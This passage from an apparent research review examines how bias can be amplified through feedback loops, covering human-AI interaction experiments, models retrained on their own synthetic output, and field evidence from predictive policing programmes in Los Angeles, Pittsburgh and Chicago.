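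Before seeing any pictures, participants already assumed that most of these workers were men. The mostly male results left that assumption roughly unchanged, and the balanced results reversed it, so in this experiment the biased results preserved the stereotype rather than amplifying it. In a follow-up with 137 people, mostly male results did strengthen the assumption, and results with 70 percent women pushed it in the opposite direction.

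Vlasceanu and Amodio chose obscure trades so that participants would have few existing beliefs about them. Pictures probably have less effect on people's views of familiar jobs. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 study by Kay in which image results shifted people's perceptions of the gender mix in occupations by about 7 percent.

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 423 Americans to run real online searches for pictures of occupations, news text about occupations, or unrelated things such as apples. The 54 occupations came from science, technology and the arts, and participants then rated each one from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The picture group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from zero than those of either other group. The difference was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which the text group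 rated at −0.32 and the picture group at −0.62.

Google's pictures also showed a higher proportion of men than the American workforce. Across 685 occupations, the average on the same scale was 0.08 (54 percent men) in official statistics and 0.15 (57.5 percent men) in the pictures.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports that women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although women in the American workforce are about as old as men. In an experiment with 459 people, those who found and uploaded a picture of a woman in an occupation guessed a lower age for its workers, by 5.5 years on average, than those who uploaded a picture of a man.

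Most of that gap may not be due to the pictures. Participants chose which picture to upload, and someone who already thought of an occupation as young and female might well have chosen a picture of a young woman. Comparison with a control group that saw no pictures of workers gives a better idea of the effect. This group guessed an average age about two years lower for occupations they considered mostly female. Searching for pictures widened this gap by about 0.8 years.

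Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether the same assumption would appear in résumés written by a language model and then affect how it scored them. In June 2024 they had ChatGPT, running the small model GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for men and women in the same 54 occupations. The women were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to score the résumés out of 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's, although young women scored higher than young men.

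An employer who used the same model for both tasks would be treating invented experience as a fact about the applicant. However, each extra year of age added only about 0.04 points, so a difference of 1.6 years would change a score by less than a tenth of a point, which could matter only between applicants who were almost tied. The test included no recruiters, and newer models may behave differently.

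### From people to a model and back to people

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested more of the loop in one experiment. It ran in three stages:

1. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and said whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53 percent of the time.
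2. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on those 5,000 answers. It classified 65 percent of new sets as sad, although again only half were.
3. Another 50 people did the task alone, then did 300 more rounds in which they answered, saw the model's answer and could change their own. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the model's, were "sad" 50 percent of the time at the start and 61 percent of the time in the last block of rounds.

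The model exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy, with only 63 percent correct. If answers have nothing to do with the faces but happen to be "sad" 53 percent of the time, a model that always answers "sad" will match 53 percent of them, while one that answers "sad" at random 53 percent of the time will match only 50.2 percent. A model trained to match as many answers as possible will therefore always choose "sad". When Glickman and Sharot trained a model on answers of this kind, it did so. When they used accurate answers with the same 3-point tilt, the model's bias was also 3 points.

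They also ran a version with people in place of the model. Fifty participants studied answers from the original group and then judged new sets, and they answered "sad" 55 percent of the time, which was not significantly more than the group they had learned from. To separate the effect of the answers from the effect of calling them AI, the researchers misled some of the people in the last stage about where the answers came from:

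| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "Sad" answers, first block | "Sad" answers, last block | Changed their answer when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 33% |
| Model | a person | 50.5% | 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 32% |
| People | a person | no clear trend, 51.5% on average | no clear trend, 51.5% on average | 11% |

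The label did more than the answers themselves to make people change their minds immediately, but both contributed to the bias that people learned over time. In every condition, though, participants ended up no more biased than the answers they had seen. The bias became exaggerated when the model learned from people, and the people who used the model then moved towards its answers.

In a separate experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One algorithm overestimated this by 25 percentage points on average. After 30 rounds with it, people's own estimates were about 2 points higher than before. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, though the two had changed their judgements by similar amounts.

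Glickman and Sharot's last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85 percent of the time. Participants chose the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces, one man and one woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black). They picked the white man 32 percent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38 percent of the time afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share choosing the white man went from 28 to 27 percent. The shift is modest, but the pictures were on screen for only a second and a half at a time.

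### Which links researchers have tested together

None of these studies follows a loop all the way back to its starting point:

| Study | What it tested | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Word and colleagues | Race to interviewer's manner, and manner to performance, with different people | Whether a poor interview confirms the interviewer's belief |
| Rosenthal and Jacobson | Teacher's expectation to pupil's score | Whether the new score shapes the next teacher's expectation |
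| Glover and colleagues | Manager's bias to cashier's performance, with some evidence on contact between them | Whether performance affects contracts or later hiring |
| Vlasceanu and Amodio | Pictures to belief and hiring choice, with the same people | Whether such choices change later pictures |
| Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) | Pictures to belief | Whether the belief changes real decisions |
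| Guilbeault and colleagues (2025) | Pictures to belief, and a model's assumption to its résumés and scores | Whether recruiters follow the scores |
| Glickman and Sharot | People's answers to a model, and the model to new people's answers | Whether those answers make the next model more biased |

Glickman and Sharot come closest to testing the full loop. They could have gone on to train a second model on the answers of the people who had used the first. If those answers were as noisy as the original ones, the second model would probably exaggerate the bias again, but the bias might also level off. Researchers have run several rounds of training models on other models' output, but those experiments don't show how people would respond between rounds.

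Multiplying the effects in the table would not reliably estimate the strength of a whole loop, because the studies measured different things in different people, from American survey volunteers to French cashiers. A link that is strong in one setting may also be missing in another. For example, a recruiter who sees a candidate's work may pay little attention to the kind of picture that swayed people choosing between strangers.

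### Whether the effects last

Most of the laboratory experiments measured people's beliefs within minutes. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the learned bias persists and say this needs further research. Vlasceanu and Amodio suggest that repeated exposure to search results might have a cumulative effect, but their participants saw only one set of pictures for each trade.

The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from the 2024 experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues. Three days later, the people who had searched for pictures still automatically associated men with science and women with the arts more strongly than the control group did. The researchers call these results suggestive, because scores on tests of automatic association were less stable across their studies than the ratings people gave openly. They did not report a similar follow-up for those ratings.

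A short-lived effect can still sustain a loop if its cause keeps recurring. The supermarket cashiers were soon on another shift with a biased manager, so they did not need to remember the behaviour for months. Glover and colleagues found that the effect of bias was, if anything, larger later in the contract, though the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who sees similar pictures every day, rather than once in an experiment, may be in the same position.

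Records can also outlast the behaviour they describe. An applicant who performs badly with a cold interviewer may do well the next day, but the first employer has already turned them down. In the supermarkets, managers posted each cashier's scanning speed in the break room every week, and the chain considered performance when it offered new contracts. A slow shift could therefore count against a cashier months later, even if she returned to her usual speed the next morning.

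## Experiments with models trained on model output

Glickman and Sharot trained one model on people's answers and went no further. Computer scientists have run longer chains, in which each model learns partly from the output of the one before. They usually leave people out, which lets them follow a loop for dozens of rounds. The loop they imitate runs like this:

1. A company releases a model that writes text, makes pictures or labels photographs.
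2. People publish some of its output, or the company logs it.
3. The developers of the next model collect that output along with material made by people.
4. They train the next model on the mixture, often without knowing which items came from a model.

### Sampling or always choosing the likeliest answer

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) analyzes this loop formally. Its example is software that tags photographs. Some users post pictures with the software's tags, others write their own, and the next version learns from both. If the software often tags female doctors as nurses, those mistaken tags enter the next version's training data.

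Whether the bias grows depends on how the model chooses between plausible tags. Suppose that a data set contains 1,000 pictures of women in hospital clothes, 700 tagged "nurse" and 300 tagged "doctor", and that nothing in the pictures shows which tag is right. A model that samples tags according to their probability will tag about 70 percent of similar new pictures "nurse", which matches the data. A model that always gives the most likely tag will tag all of them "nurse". Adding 1,000 pictures tagged this way to the data would raise the share tagged "nurse" from 70 to 85 percent.

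Developers still have a good reason to choose a model's most likely answer, because it is right more often than a sampled one. Glickman and Sharot's model exaggerated people's bias because favoring the most likely answer also made it right more often.

In Taori and Hashimoto's set-up, each round adds m items labelled by people and k items labelled by the current model, and the developers retrain on everything collected so far. The bias measure can be any statistic of the labels, such as the share that are female. Amplification is the difference between that statistic in the model's output and in the original human data. If a model's output never differs from its training data by more than δ, Taori and Hashimoto prove that, however many rounds follow,

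amplification ≤ δ · (m + k)/m.

At worst, each model adds δ to the bias in its training data. If the data have an excess bias of b, the k new items from the model have an excess of b + δ and the m new items from people have none. The excess in the data stops growing when b = k(b + δ)/(m + k), or b = kδ/m. The model's own excess is then b + δ, which equals the limit above. The limit is 2δ if models label half of the new items and 5δ if they label 80 percent.

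Taori and Hashimoto tested this on three tasks. The most stable was sorting small pictures, half of them dogs, into ten classes. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80 percent of the new labels, the share of pictures it labeled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. This model chose the likeliest label, but classifiers that fit their training data exactly can behave like samplers when the correct label is uncertain. It is as if they gave each new picture the label of the training picture it most resembles.

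The other tasks were naming the person and activity in a photograph, and completing sentences with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For the sentences, they compared nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the likely ones, with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. Models supplied 80 percent of the new data:

| Measure | Human data | First model | Last model |
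|---|---|---|---|
| Female labels, for activities where women were the majority | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Toxic sentences, nucleus sampling | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Toxic sentences, beam search | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per text, nucleus sampling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per text, beam search | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

(Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks because repetitive text tended to be full of them.)

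Most of the gender bias appeared before any feedback. The first model raised the female share from 70 to 90 percent, and 16 rounds of retraining added 7 points, or 5 when people labelled half of the new pictures. For activities where men were the majority, the share of male labels grew. The toxicity results show that a loop can also reduce a harmful trait. The first model was already less toxic than the human text, and beam search lowered toxicity further.

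As a remedy, Taori and Hashimoto deliberately overfitted the beam-search model by training it until it closely reproduced the training text. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but the text became less coherent and the memorisation rate rose from 11 to 25 percent.

### Fairness across generations

Sampling keeps the split at 70:30 only on average. Suppose each model produces 100 pictures and the next model learns only from those. If one picture in 100 shows a rare kind of person, there is a 37 percent chance that the next 100 will contain none, and later models will then have no examples to learn from. Researchers call this gradual loss of variety "model collapse".

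In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied how training models on the output of earlier models affects minority groups. They trained models in chains. In some chains, each classifier learned from labels supplied by the previous classifier. In others, each image generator also learned from the previous generator's images. They used two datasets of digit images, coloured to create artificial majority and minority groups, and two datasets of faces.

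In the chains of classifiers, accuracy on the digits fell by 10 to 15 percent over 40 generations, and the gap between the groups' results widened. The chains of generators did more damage. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the minority group (defined by gender) eventually disappeared from the generated pictures. One digit generator, however, ended up producing something like an 8 every time but still in both groups' colours, and the pictures generated from FairFace, the other face collection, deteriorated but kept their balance of groups.

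The results for faces are weaker evidence than those for digits, because the first models were already poor. On FairFace, the first classifier identified gender correctly only 57 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. On CelebA, the classifiers' accuracy was close to chance from the start.

When Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier in the classifier-only chains against its predecessor's labels, it appeared nearly 100 percent accurate and perfectly fair. The decline showed up only when they scored it against the original labels, so a developer who tested these models on the latest data would have missed it.

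Wyllie and colleagues also tried to reverse the loop's effect. They borrowed the idea of "algorithmic reparation", which means deliberately using models to redress past discrimination instead of treating the existing data as neutral. Their version selects the examples in each training batch. For a batch of 100, the software draws from 125 candidates, taking equal numbers from every combination of group and label where possible, and fills any remaining places at random.

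Suppose 125 candidates are divided among four combinations in groups of 60, 35, 20 and 10. The software takes 25, 25, 20 and 10 from these groups, then fills the last 20 places in the batch from the remaining candidates in the two largest. The smallest combination rises from 8 percent of the candidates to 10 percent of the batch. If each later generator exactly reproduces the share in the batch before it, the same procedure raises that share to 12.5 percent in the next batch and to 25 percent after six generations.

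In practice the generators were not that accurate, and the results were mixed. Curating the classifiers' batches reduced unfairness on three of the four data sets. It failed on FairFace because the first generator produced so few non-white faces that the software had hardly any to choose from. When the generators were in the loop too, curating their batches usually worked better, but it sometimes lowered accuracy. It can also expose a minority's pictures to more rounds of copying.

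Wyllie and colleagues describe their main design as a worst case because every model learns only from its immediate predecessor. When half of the training data was real, the decline was much slower and curating the classifiers' batches made less difference.

### Stereotypes in language models

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured an occupational stereotype over five rounds of training. They began with 27,752 real biographies from 28 professions and a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. After each round, the model wrote new biographies for the next round. In one version, it continued the opening of a real biography, so about half of the text was still written by humans. In the other, it was given three real biographies as examples and wrote a new one from scratch.

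The researchers tested for bias by giving the model real biographies and asking it to choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they compared how often the model was right about men and about women. The table shows an overall score based on the squares of these differences, with higher scores meaning larger gaps. In the "continued" columns, each round trained the previous round's model further. In the "restarted" columns, only the synthetic text carried over, and training began again from an earlier model.

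| Round | Continued, real openings | Continued, examples | Restarted, real openings | Restarted, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

A control model that kept training on human biographies stayed at about 11 to 13, so extra training alone does not explain the increase. As training continued with real openings, the model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors, in line with the stereotypes.

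Not all four versions show a bias that grows from round to round. In the third column, nearly all of the increase came in the first round, which suggests a one-off effect of synthetic text. The score also moved by 3 or 4 points between some neighbouring rounds, so small changes may be noise. In the second column, the gap returned almost to its starting point, but the model had probably not become fairer in any useful sense. By then it scored only 24.6 percent on a four-option general knowledge test, about the same as guessing.

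Other measures also gave conflicting results. In the first column's version, a gender stereotype score on one benchmark doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. Another benchmark measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching alternative. That share rose from 57.8 to 61.3 percent after one round but ended at 55.6 percent.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before general ability does. The first-round results support this conclusion, since the gap widened by 2.7 points in that version while the knowledge score barely changed. They also cite the models' improvement at predicting their training text, but this is weaker evidence because the models had generated much of that text.

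*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2025) examined political bias rather than stereotypes about people. A model trained repeatedly on synthetic text became steadily more right-leaning. The model was GPT-2 and the subject was American political news, according to a summary by Holistic AI, the company where several of the researchers worked. The researchers tried three remedies for model collapse, including overfitting, but the bias kept growing even when they controlled the collapse. They also traced bias and collapse to different sets of neurons, which suggests that preserving the quality of a model's text will not necessarily preserve its political balance.

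### Recommendations over repeated rounds

Language models now help recommend films, books and restaurants. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulated five rounds of feedback with real records from MovieLens, Amazon Books and Yelp. It tested three systems: one in which a language model wrote profiles of users and items, one in which it invented interactions for items nobody had chosen, and one in which it made the recommendations itself. In each round, simulated users accepted everything they were offered, and the system retrained on those choices.

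Recommendations became more concentrated on popular items over the five rounds. The systems that used profiles or invented interactions favoured popular items from the start. The model that made its own recommendations did not, perhaps partly because 4 to 13 percent of the items it recommended did not exist.

The stereotypes in the profiles changed much less. For gender and occupation, the loop mostly preserved errors that were there from the beginning. The language model guessed the gender of MovieLens users from the films they had watched. It exaggerated the real majority of men and misjudged the gender of a quarter of the users. Over the feedback rounds, the share it described as men rose only from 85.9 to 86.8 percent. On Amazon Books, that share fell from 12.4 to 11.9 percent. The model also got 93 percent of the MovieLens users' occupations wrong, often calling them film critics, and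 this error rate stayed about the same.

Park and colleagues also found that the model making its own recommendations sorted users into two increasingly distinct groups, although the groups had almost identical tastes in film. They suspect that the model was relying on its own earlier recommendations. For 86 to 92 percent of users, it gave the most weight to an item in their history that it had recommended. When half of the new choices were real, the share fell to between 45 and 65 percent. The drop fits their explanation, but it would also occur if the model gave the most weight to recent items, regardless of their source.

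When half of the choices were real, the popularity bias and the errors were generally weaker but did not disappear. On MovieLens, the same model became better at finding items that users would really choose, whereas it had become worse when users accepted everything. Park and colleagues describe the full-acceptance version as a stress test, not a realistic forecast.

### Models that judge their own output

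Some developers let a model generate training examples, grade them and learn from the ones it rates highly. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods and finds that the grades can be biased, inconsistent and unstable. A model may rate answer A above B, B above C, and C above A. Its grade may also change when it grades the same answer again or when the wording changes slightly.

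Random grading errors tend to average out over many grades, but a consistent preference does not. If a model always gives its own style an extra point, collecting a thousand more grades will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Pride and Prejudice* that all six models they tested favoured their own output, and that this preference grew when the models repeatedly revised their work using their own feedback. The preference was weaker in larger models and when the models received accurate feedback from outside.

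Further training does not always have this effect. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), fine-tuning on synthetic text reduced two Llama models' preference for their own summaries, and fine-tuning on human text reduced it more. Neither study measured stereotypes about people. Yang and colleagues warn in their survey that self-improvement can amplify social bias, but they rely heavily on Wyllie and colleagues' work and the political news experiment, so the survey adds little independent evidence.

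### How closely the experiments match practice

These experiments usually use a high share of synthetic data. In Taori and Hashimoto's formula, the limit on bias is five times the model's own bias when models supply 80 percent of new data, but only 1.1 times when they supply 10 percent. At 10 percent, the bias a model adds in one round of training matters far more than the feedback loop.

Real training sets also keep receiving human material. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) found that fresh data slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it. Yang and colleagues cite one study in which adding synthetic data to the real data, instead of replacing the real data, prevented collapse, and another in which even a small constant share of synthetic data did lasting harm in a simplified model. These results concern variety and accuracy, and the political news experiment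 is a reason not to assume that they also apply to bias.

New human data may be influenced by the models. Glickman and Sharot's participants picked up the model's bias and carried it into their own answers, whereas Taori and Hashimoto assume that people keep labelling things as they did before the first model appeared.

People's choices about what to publish can also destabilise a model, even one that accurately reproduces the proportions in its training data. Suppose that 70 percent of a model's pictures fit a stereotype and that people are twice as likely to post a picture that fits it as one that doesn't. Then 82 percent of the posted pictures fit the stereotype. If each new model learns only from posted pictures, the share rises to 90 percent in the next round and 95 percent in the round after that. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*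 (2024) analyses loops of this kind, in which the models move towards whatever people prefer. If people preferred pictures that broke the stereotype, the same process would weaken it.

Developers filter their data as well. Yang and colleagues describe rules that remove duplicates and low-quality web pages, and newer filters that select pages using a language model's ratings. Such filters could catch the garbled text that appears late in model collapse, but they would probably keep a well-written biography that repeats a stereotype unless they were designed to detect stereotypes. Proskurina and colleagues did not test filtering and acknowledge that it might change their results substantially. They also used a model with only half a billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

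Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* that users whom a language model serves badly can also drop out of its data. A company could therefore remove every synthetic sentence from its training data and still have a feedback loop.

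## Field evidence from predictive policing

Police departments have sent officers to places picked by forecasting software since about 2011. Researchers can use their records to test what the Oakland and Baltimore simulations had to assume. Extra patrols can raise recorded crime, because officers discover more offences, or lower it by deterring crime. Field studies have measured both effects over short periods, but none has followed a forecasting system through many rounds to see whether a disparity grows.

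### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) describes the best-known test, which took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Officers received a daily map of twenty boxes, each 500 feet on a side, to patrol when they had time to spare. The patrols were meant to prevent burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Either a police crime analyst or PredPol's algorithm, which was adapted from earthquake models, selected the boxes. Each division's map was chosen at random each day, and officers did not know who or what had made it.

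The table adds up the three divisions' arrests of Black, Latino and white people, adjusted for unequal numbers of days:

| | Analyst's map | Software's map |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests across the divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black share | 41% | 41% |
| Latino share | 45% | 46% |
| White share | 14% | 13% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black share inside the boxes | 49% | 56% |
| Arrests per 100 recorded crimes inside the boxes | 9.9 | 8.9 |

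Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests across the divisions (p = 0.70). If the two kinds of map led to the same mix, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 70 percent of the time. The difference inside the boxes was also compatible with chance (p = 0.40).

This test is not very sensitive, because only 6 percent of the arrests on the software's days happened inside the boxes. Even if all 157 additional arrests there had been of Black people and nothing else had changed, the Black share of arrests across the divisions would have risen only from 41 to 43 percent, a difference that might well have gone undetected.

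Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled, but the software's boxes also contained more than twice as many recorded crimes as the analysts' boxes. Brantingham and colleagues therefore attribute the extra arrests to better forecasts. Their explanation is plausible, but arrests per recorded crime are an imperfect test of it. An officer who discovers an offence on patrol and makes an arrest may add to both counts, so the ratio could stay the same even if patrols produced many of the extra records.

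The study also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Arrests make up only 1.6 percent of the department's contacts with the public.

The Markup describes the study as research by PredPol's founders. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, notes that a 2015 paper on the software's effect on crime had several authors with a financial stake in the company. These interests are a good reason to want an independent replication, although the random assignment made the result harder to bias and anyone can redo the calculations from the published counts.

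### Why the trial could not reveal a loop

The software's map and the analyst's map both drew on the same growing body of records. If patrols in one neighbourhood add ten offences a month to those records, then after a year 120 extra offences influence both the software's map on Monday and the analyst's map on Tuesday. Police then send more officers to the neighbourhood on both days. A comparison of the two kinds of day shows no difference, although the feedback loop has been running all year.

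The trial also compared the software with analysts, who may have relied on the same skewed records, rather than with patrols that ignored past crime. A tie means the software did no worse than the analysts. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their results whether the arrests were already biased.

Their main argument against a loop is that the software learned from burglaries and car crimes that the public had reported, not from arrests. A drug arrest inside a box therefore could not raise the next forecast for that box. They also argue that if a loop did arise, it would send police towards places where residents were calling for help.

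The trial gives this argument some support. At the average amount of patrol time, crime was 7.4 percent lower with the software's maps and 3.5 percent lower with the analysts' maps. The 7.4 percent reduction was statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the software did better than the analysts. When patrols reduce reported crime, they also lower the figures that would be used to send them back to the same places.

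Reported crime is not a neutral measure, since the Bogotá survey found large differences in how often victims go to the police. Not every department used only reported crime, either. PredPol told its clients to leave out drug offences, but The Markup found nearly 9,600 drug-related forecasts for Piscataway, New Jersey. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses data on arrests or on crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

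### Comparing places with and without extra patrols

An experiment in Pittsburgh came closer to testing the effect of patrols. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, divided each of the city's six police zones in half. Every week they forecast the likeliest places for serious violent crime in both halves, but gave the police the forecasts for only one. The halves swapped roles each week for a year. Hot spots disclosed to the police received an average of 12.9 patrols a week, compared with 1.9 for the others.

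The listed hot spots had 24 fewer serious violent crimes (a 25 percent reduction) and 25 fewer Black and other non-white victims (a 40 percent reduction). Police analysts counted four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols or in the half-hour after them. Two were for minor drug offences and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no evidence that the Pittsburgh patrols led to excessive arrests of minorities. The patrols made four arrests, too few to compare by race or to feed much of a loop through arrest records. That count excludes stops that did not end in an arrest. The researchers stress that officers were told to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement, and that aggressive patrols could do substantial harm.

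The experiment targeted violent crimes partly to avoid a feedback loop, because people tend to report such crimes whether or not police are nearby. Half of the hot spots were places with the most violent crime over the previous year, and these covered 1.8 percent of the city during the experiment. The other half were places where a model predicted a temporary rise, and these covered 9 percent. Forecasting changes instead of totals therefore kept patrols from returning to the same few blocks, but 19 of the 24 prevented crimes were in the places with persistently high totals.

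The weekly swap has the same drawback as the daily draw in Los Angeles. Each half of a zone had extra patrols every other week, and the researchers updated the forecasts with new records from the whole city, so any cumulative effect would have reached both sides of the comparison.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, used a natural experiment in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used in their daytime forecasts. Officers then received a new set of boxes, while the software kept calculating the old set but did not send it to them. Jabri compared the old boxes before and after officers stopped seeing them, allowing for each location's crime history and for overlap with the new boxes.

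| Incidents per 1,000 boxes in a day shift | Average | Effect of sending the boxes to officers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | 9.3 | 2.9 fewer |
| Calls about shots fired | 0.5 | 0.6 more |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | 0.8 more (marginally significant) |

Jabri concludes that the direction of a loop depends on which crimes the software uses. Calls about gunfire went into the forecasts and rose, which would have kept patrols coming back to the same boxes. Most of the serious crimes also went into the forecasts, and they fell by about five times as much as the gunfire calls rose. The patrols therefore probably made the boxes look safer overall, so the software would have tended to move officers elsewhere. Traffic incidents did not go into the forecasts, but a department that included them could have created a loop in which patrolling a box led to more patrols there.

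Arrests nevertheless became more racially unequal. In the boxes and the squares around them, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, while arrests of Black people did not (p = 0.02 for the difference in proportional effects). There was also weaker evidence of additional arrests of Black people in traffic incidents inside the boxes.

This is compatible with the Los Angeles result. Software may choose places no worse than analysts do, and directed patrols may still widen a racial gap in either case. But Jabri had no data on where officers actually went, and relied partly on an official's statement that the timing of the change was random. The study also estimates only the immediate effect of a box, so it cannot show whether the gap would have grown over successive forecasts.

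### Millions of forecasts, few records of patrols

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) covered far more places but had much less information about what police did. The reporters analysed 5.9 million forecasts that PredPol had made for 38 American cities and counties between February 2018 and January 2021 and left on an unsecured server. They estimated that the forecasts could have directed patrols affecting more than one in 33 US residents.

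In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. Across all neighbourhoods the relationship was weaker. The median correlation between the number of forecasts and the Black share of residents was 0.16, and the median correlation with the share of households earning under $45,000 was 0.27.

PredPol's chief executive replied that people in the targeted areas reported more crime. The Markup could not check whether the forecasts were accurate, so the pattern does not show how much of the targeting was unjustified. Some of it was clearly excessive. In Jacksonville, Texas, the software forecast 3,276 assaults at one public housing complex in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, only four for assault or domestic violence. PredPol said the department had set up too many shifts, which produced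 repeat forecasts.

A study led by one of PredPol's founders had already estimated that in Indianapolis the software would have exposed Latino residents to two to four times as much patrolling as white residents, and Black residents to 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap with some loss of accuracy. PredPol did not adopt it, arguing that it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

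A feedback loop also requires officers to act on the forecasts, and many apparently did not. Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, logged responses to fewer than 2 percent of their forecasts, although the log may have been incomplete. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, never passed the forecasts on to individual officers. The Markup found that in the 11 departments that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same on days with and without a forecast.

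The investigation therefore provides good evidence that forecasts were spread unequally across neighbourhoods, but little evidence that they changed policing. Because it added up each neighbourhood's forecasts over the whole period, it also cannot show whether the inequality was growing.

### Chicago's list of people

The Chicago Police Department's Strategic Subject List ranked individuals by their estimated risk of shooting someone or being shot. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, evaluated a 2013 pilot of the list. A statistical model picked the pilot's 426 names from records of who had been arrested together. Commanders decided for themselves what to do about the people on the list.

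Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects in unsolved shootings, which would mean the label changed whom the police arrested. But the researchers could match people only on characteristics in the data, so some of the gap in arrests may reflect real involvement in violence.

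In later versions, such arrests could raise a person's score. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), these versions used arrests for violence and weapons offences, whether or not they led to a conviction. From March 2015, officers mentioned the scores in arrest reports. Some people with high scores received an official warning, after which they could face harsher charges if police arrested them again.

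Every step in a feedback loop was therefore possible, but the evidence for the steps comes from different versions. RAND found the extra arrests with the first version, while the inspector general examined the last two. Neither the police department nor RAND evaluated versions two to five. The department also left the scores unchanged from August 2016 to January 2019, so a new arrest could not raise anyone's score during that period.

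The scores encouraged a stereotype even without being updated. By 2018 almost 400,000 people had a score, because the model scored everyone arrested in a four-year period. Someone with a gunshot wound and no arrests had no score. One district commander thought about 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were gang members. In the department's data, 16 percent were confirmed gang members.

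### Predictive policing in 2026

Many of the best-known systems are no longer in use. Chicago ended its scoring programme in November 2019. Los Angeles closed LASER, a programme that targeted individuals, in 2019 and dropped PredPol in 2020. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used an algorithm to choose people, including children, for repeated home visits. It agreed to end the programme permanently in a 2024 legal settlement.

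Departments often gave up the software because they did not find it useful. Of the 13 that answered The Markup's questions in 2021, 11 had stopped using PredPol, and only one directly expressed concern about the racial and economic disparities. The Markup's *Prediction* series later found that fewer than 1 percent of the forecasts for Plainfield were correct. A randomised trial of a different system in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

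Police can still buy crime forecasts. According to the R Street Institute, SoundThinking took over the clients of Geolitica, formerly PredPol, and now sells forecasting as part of a larger set of police products.

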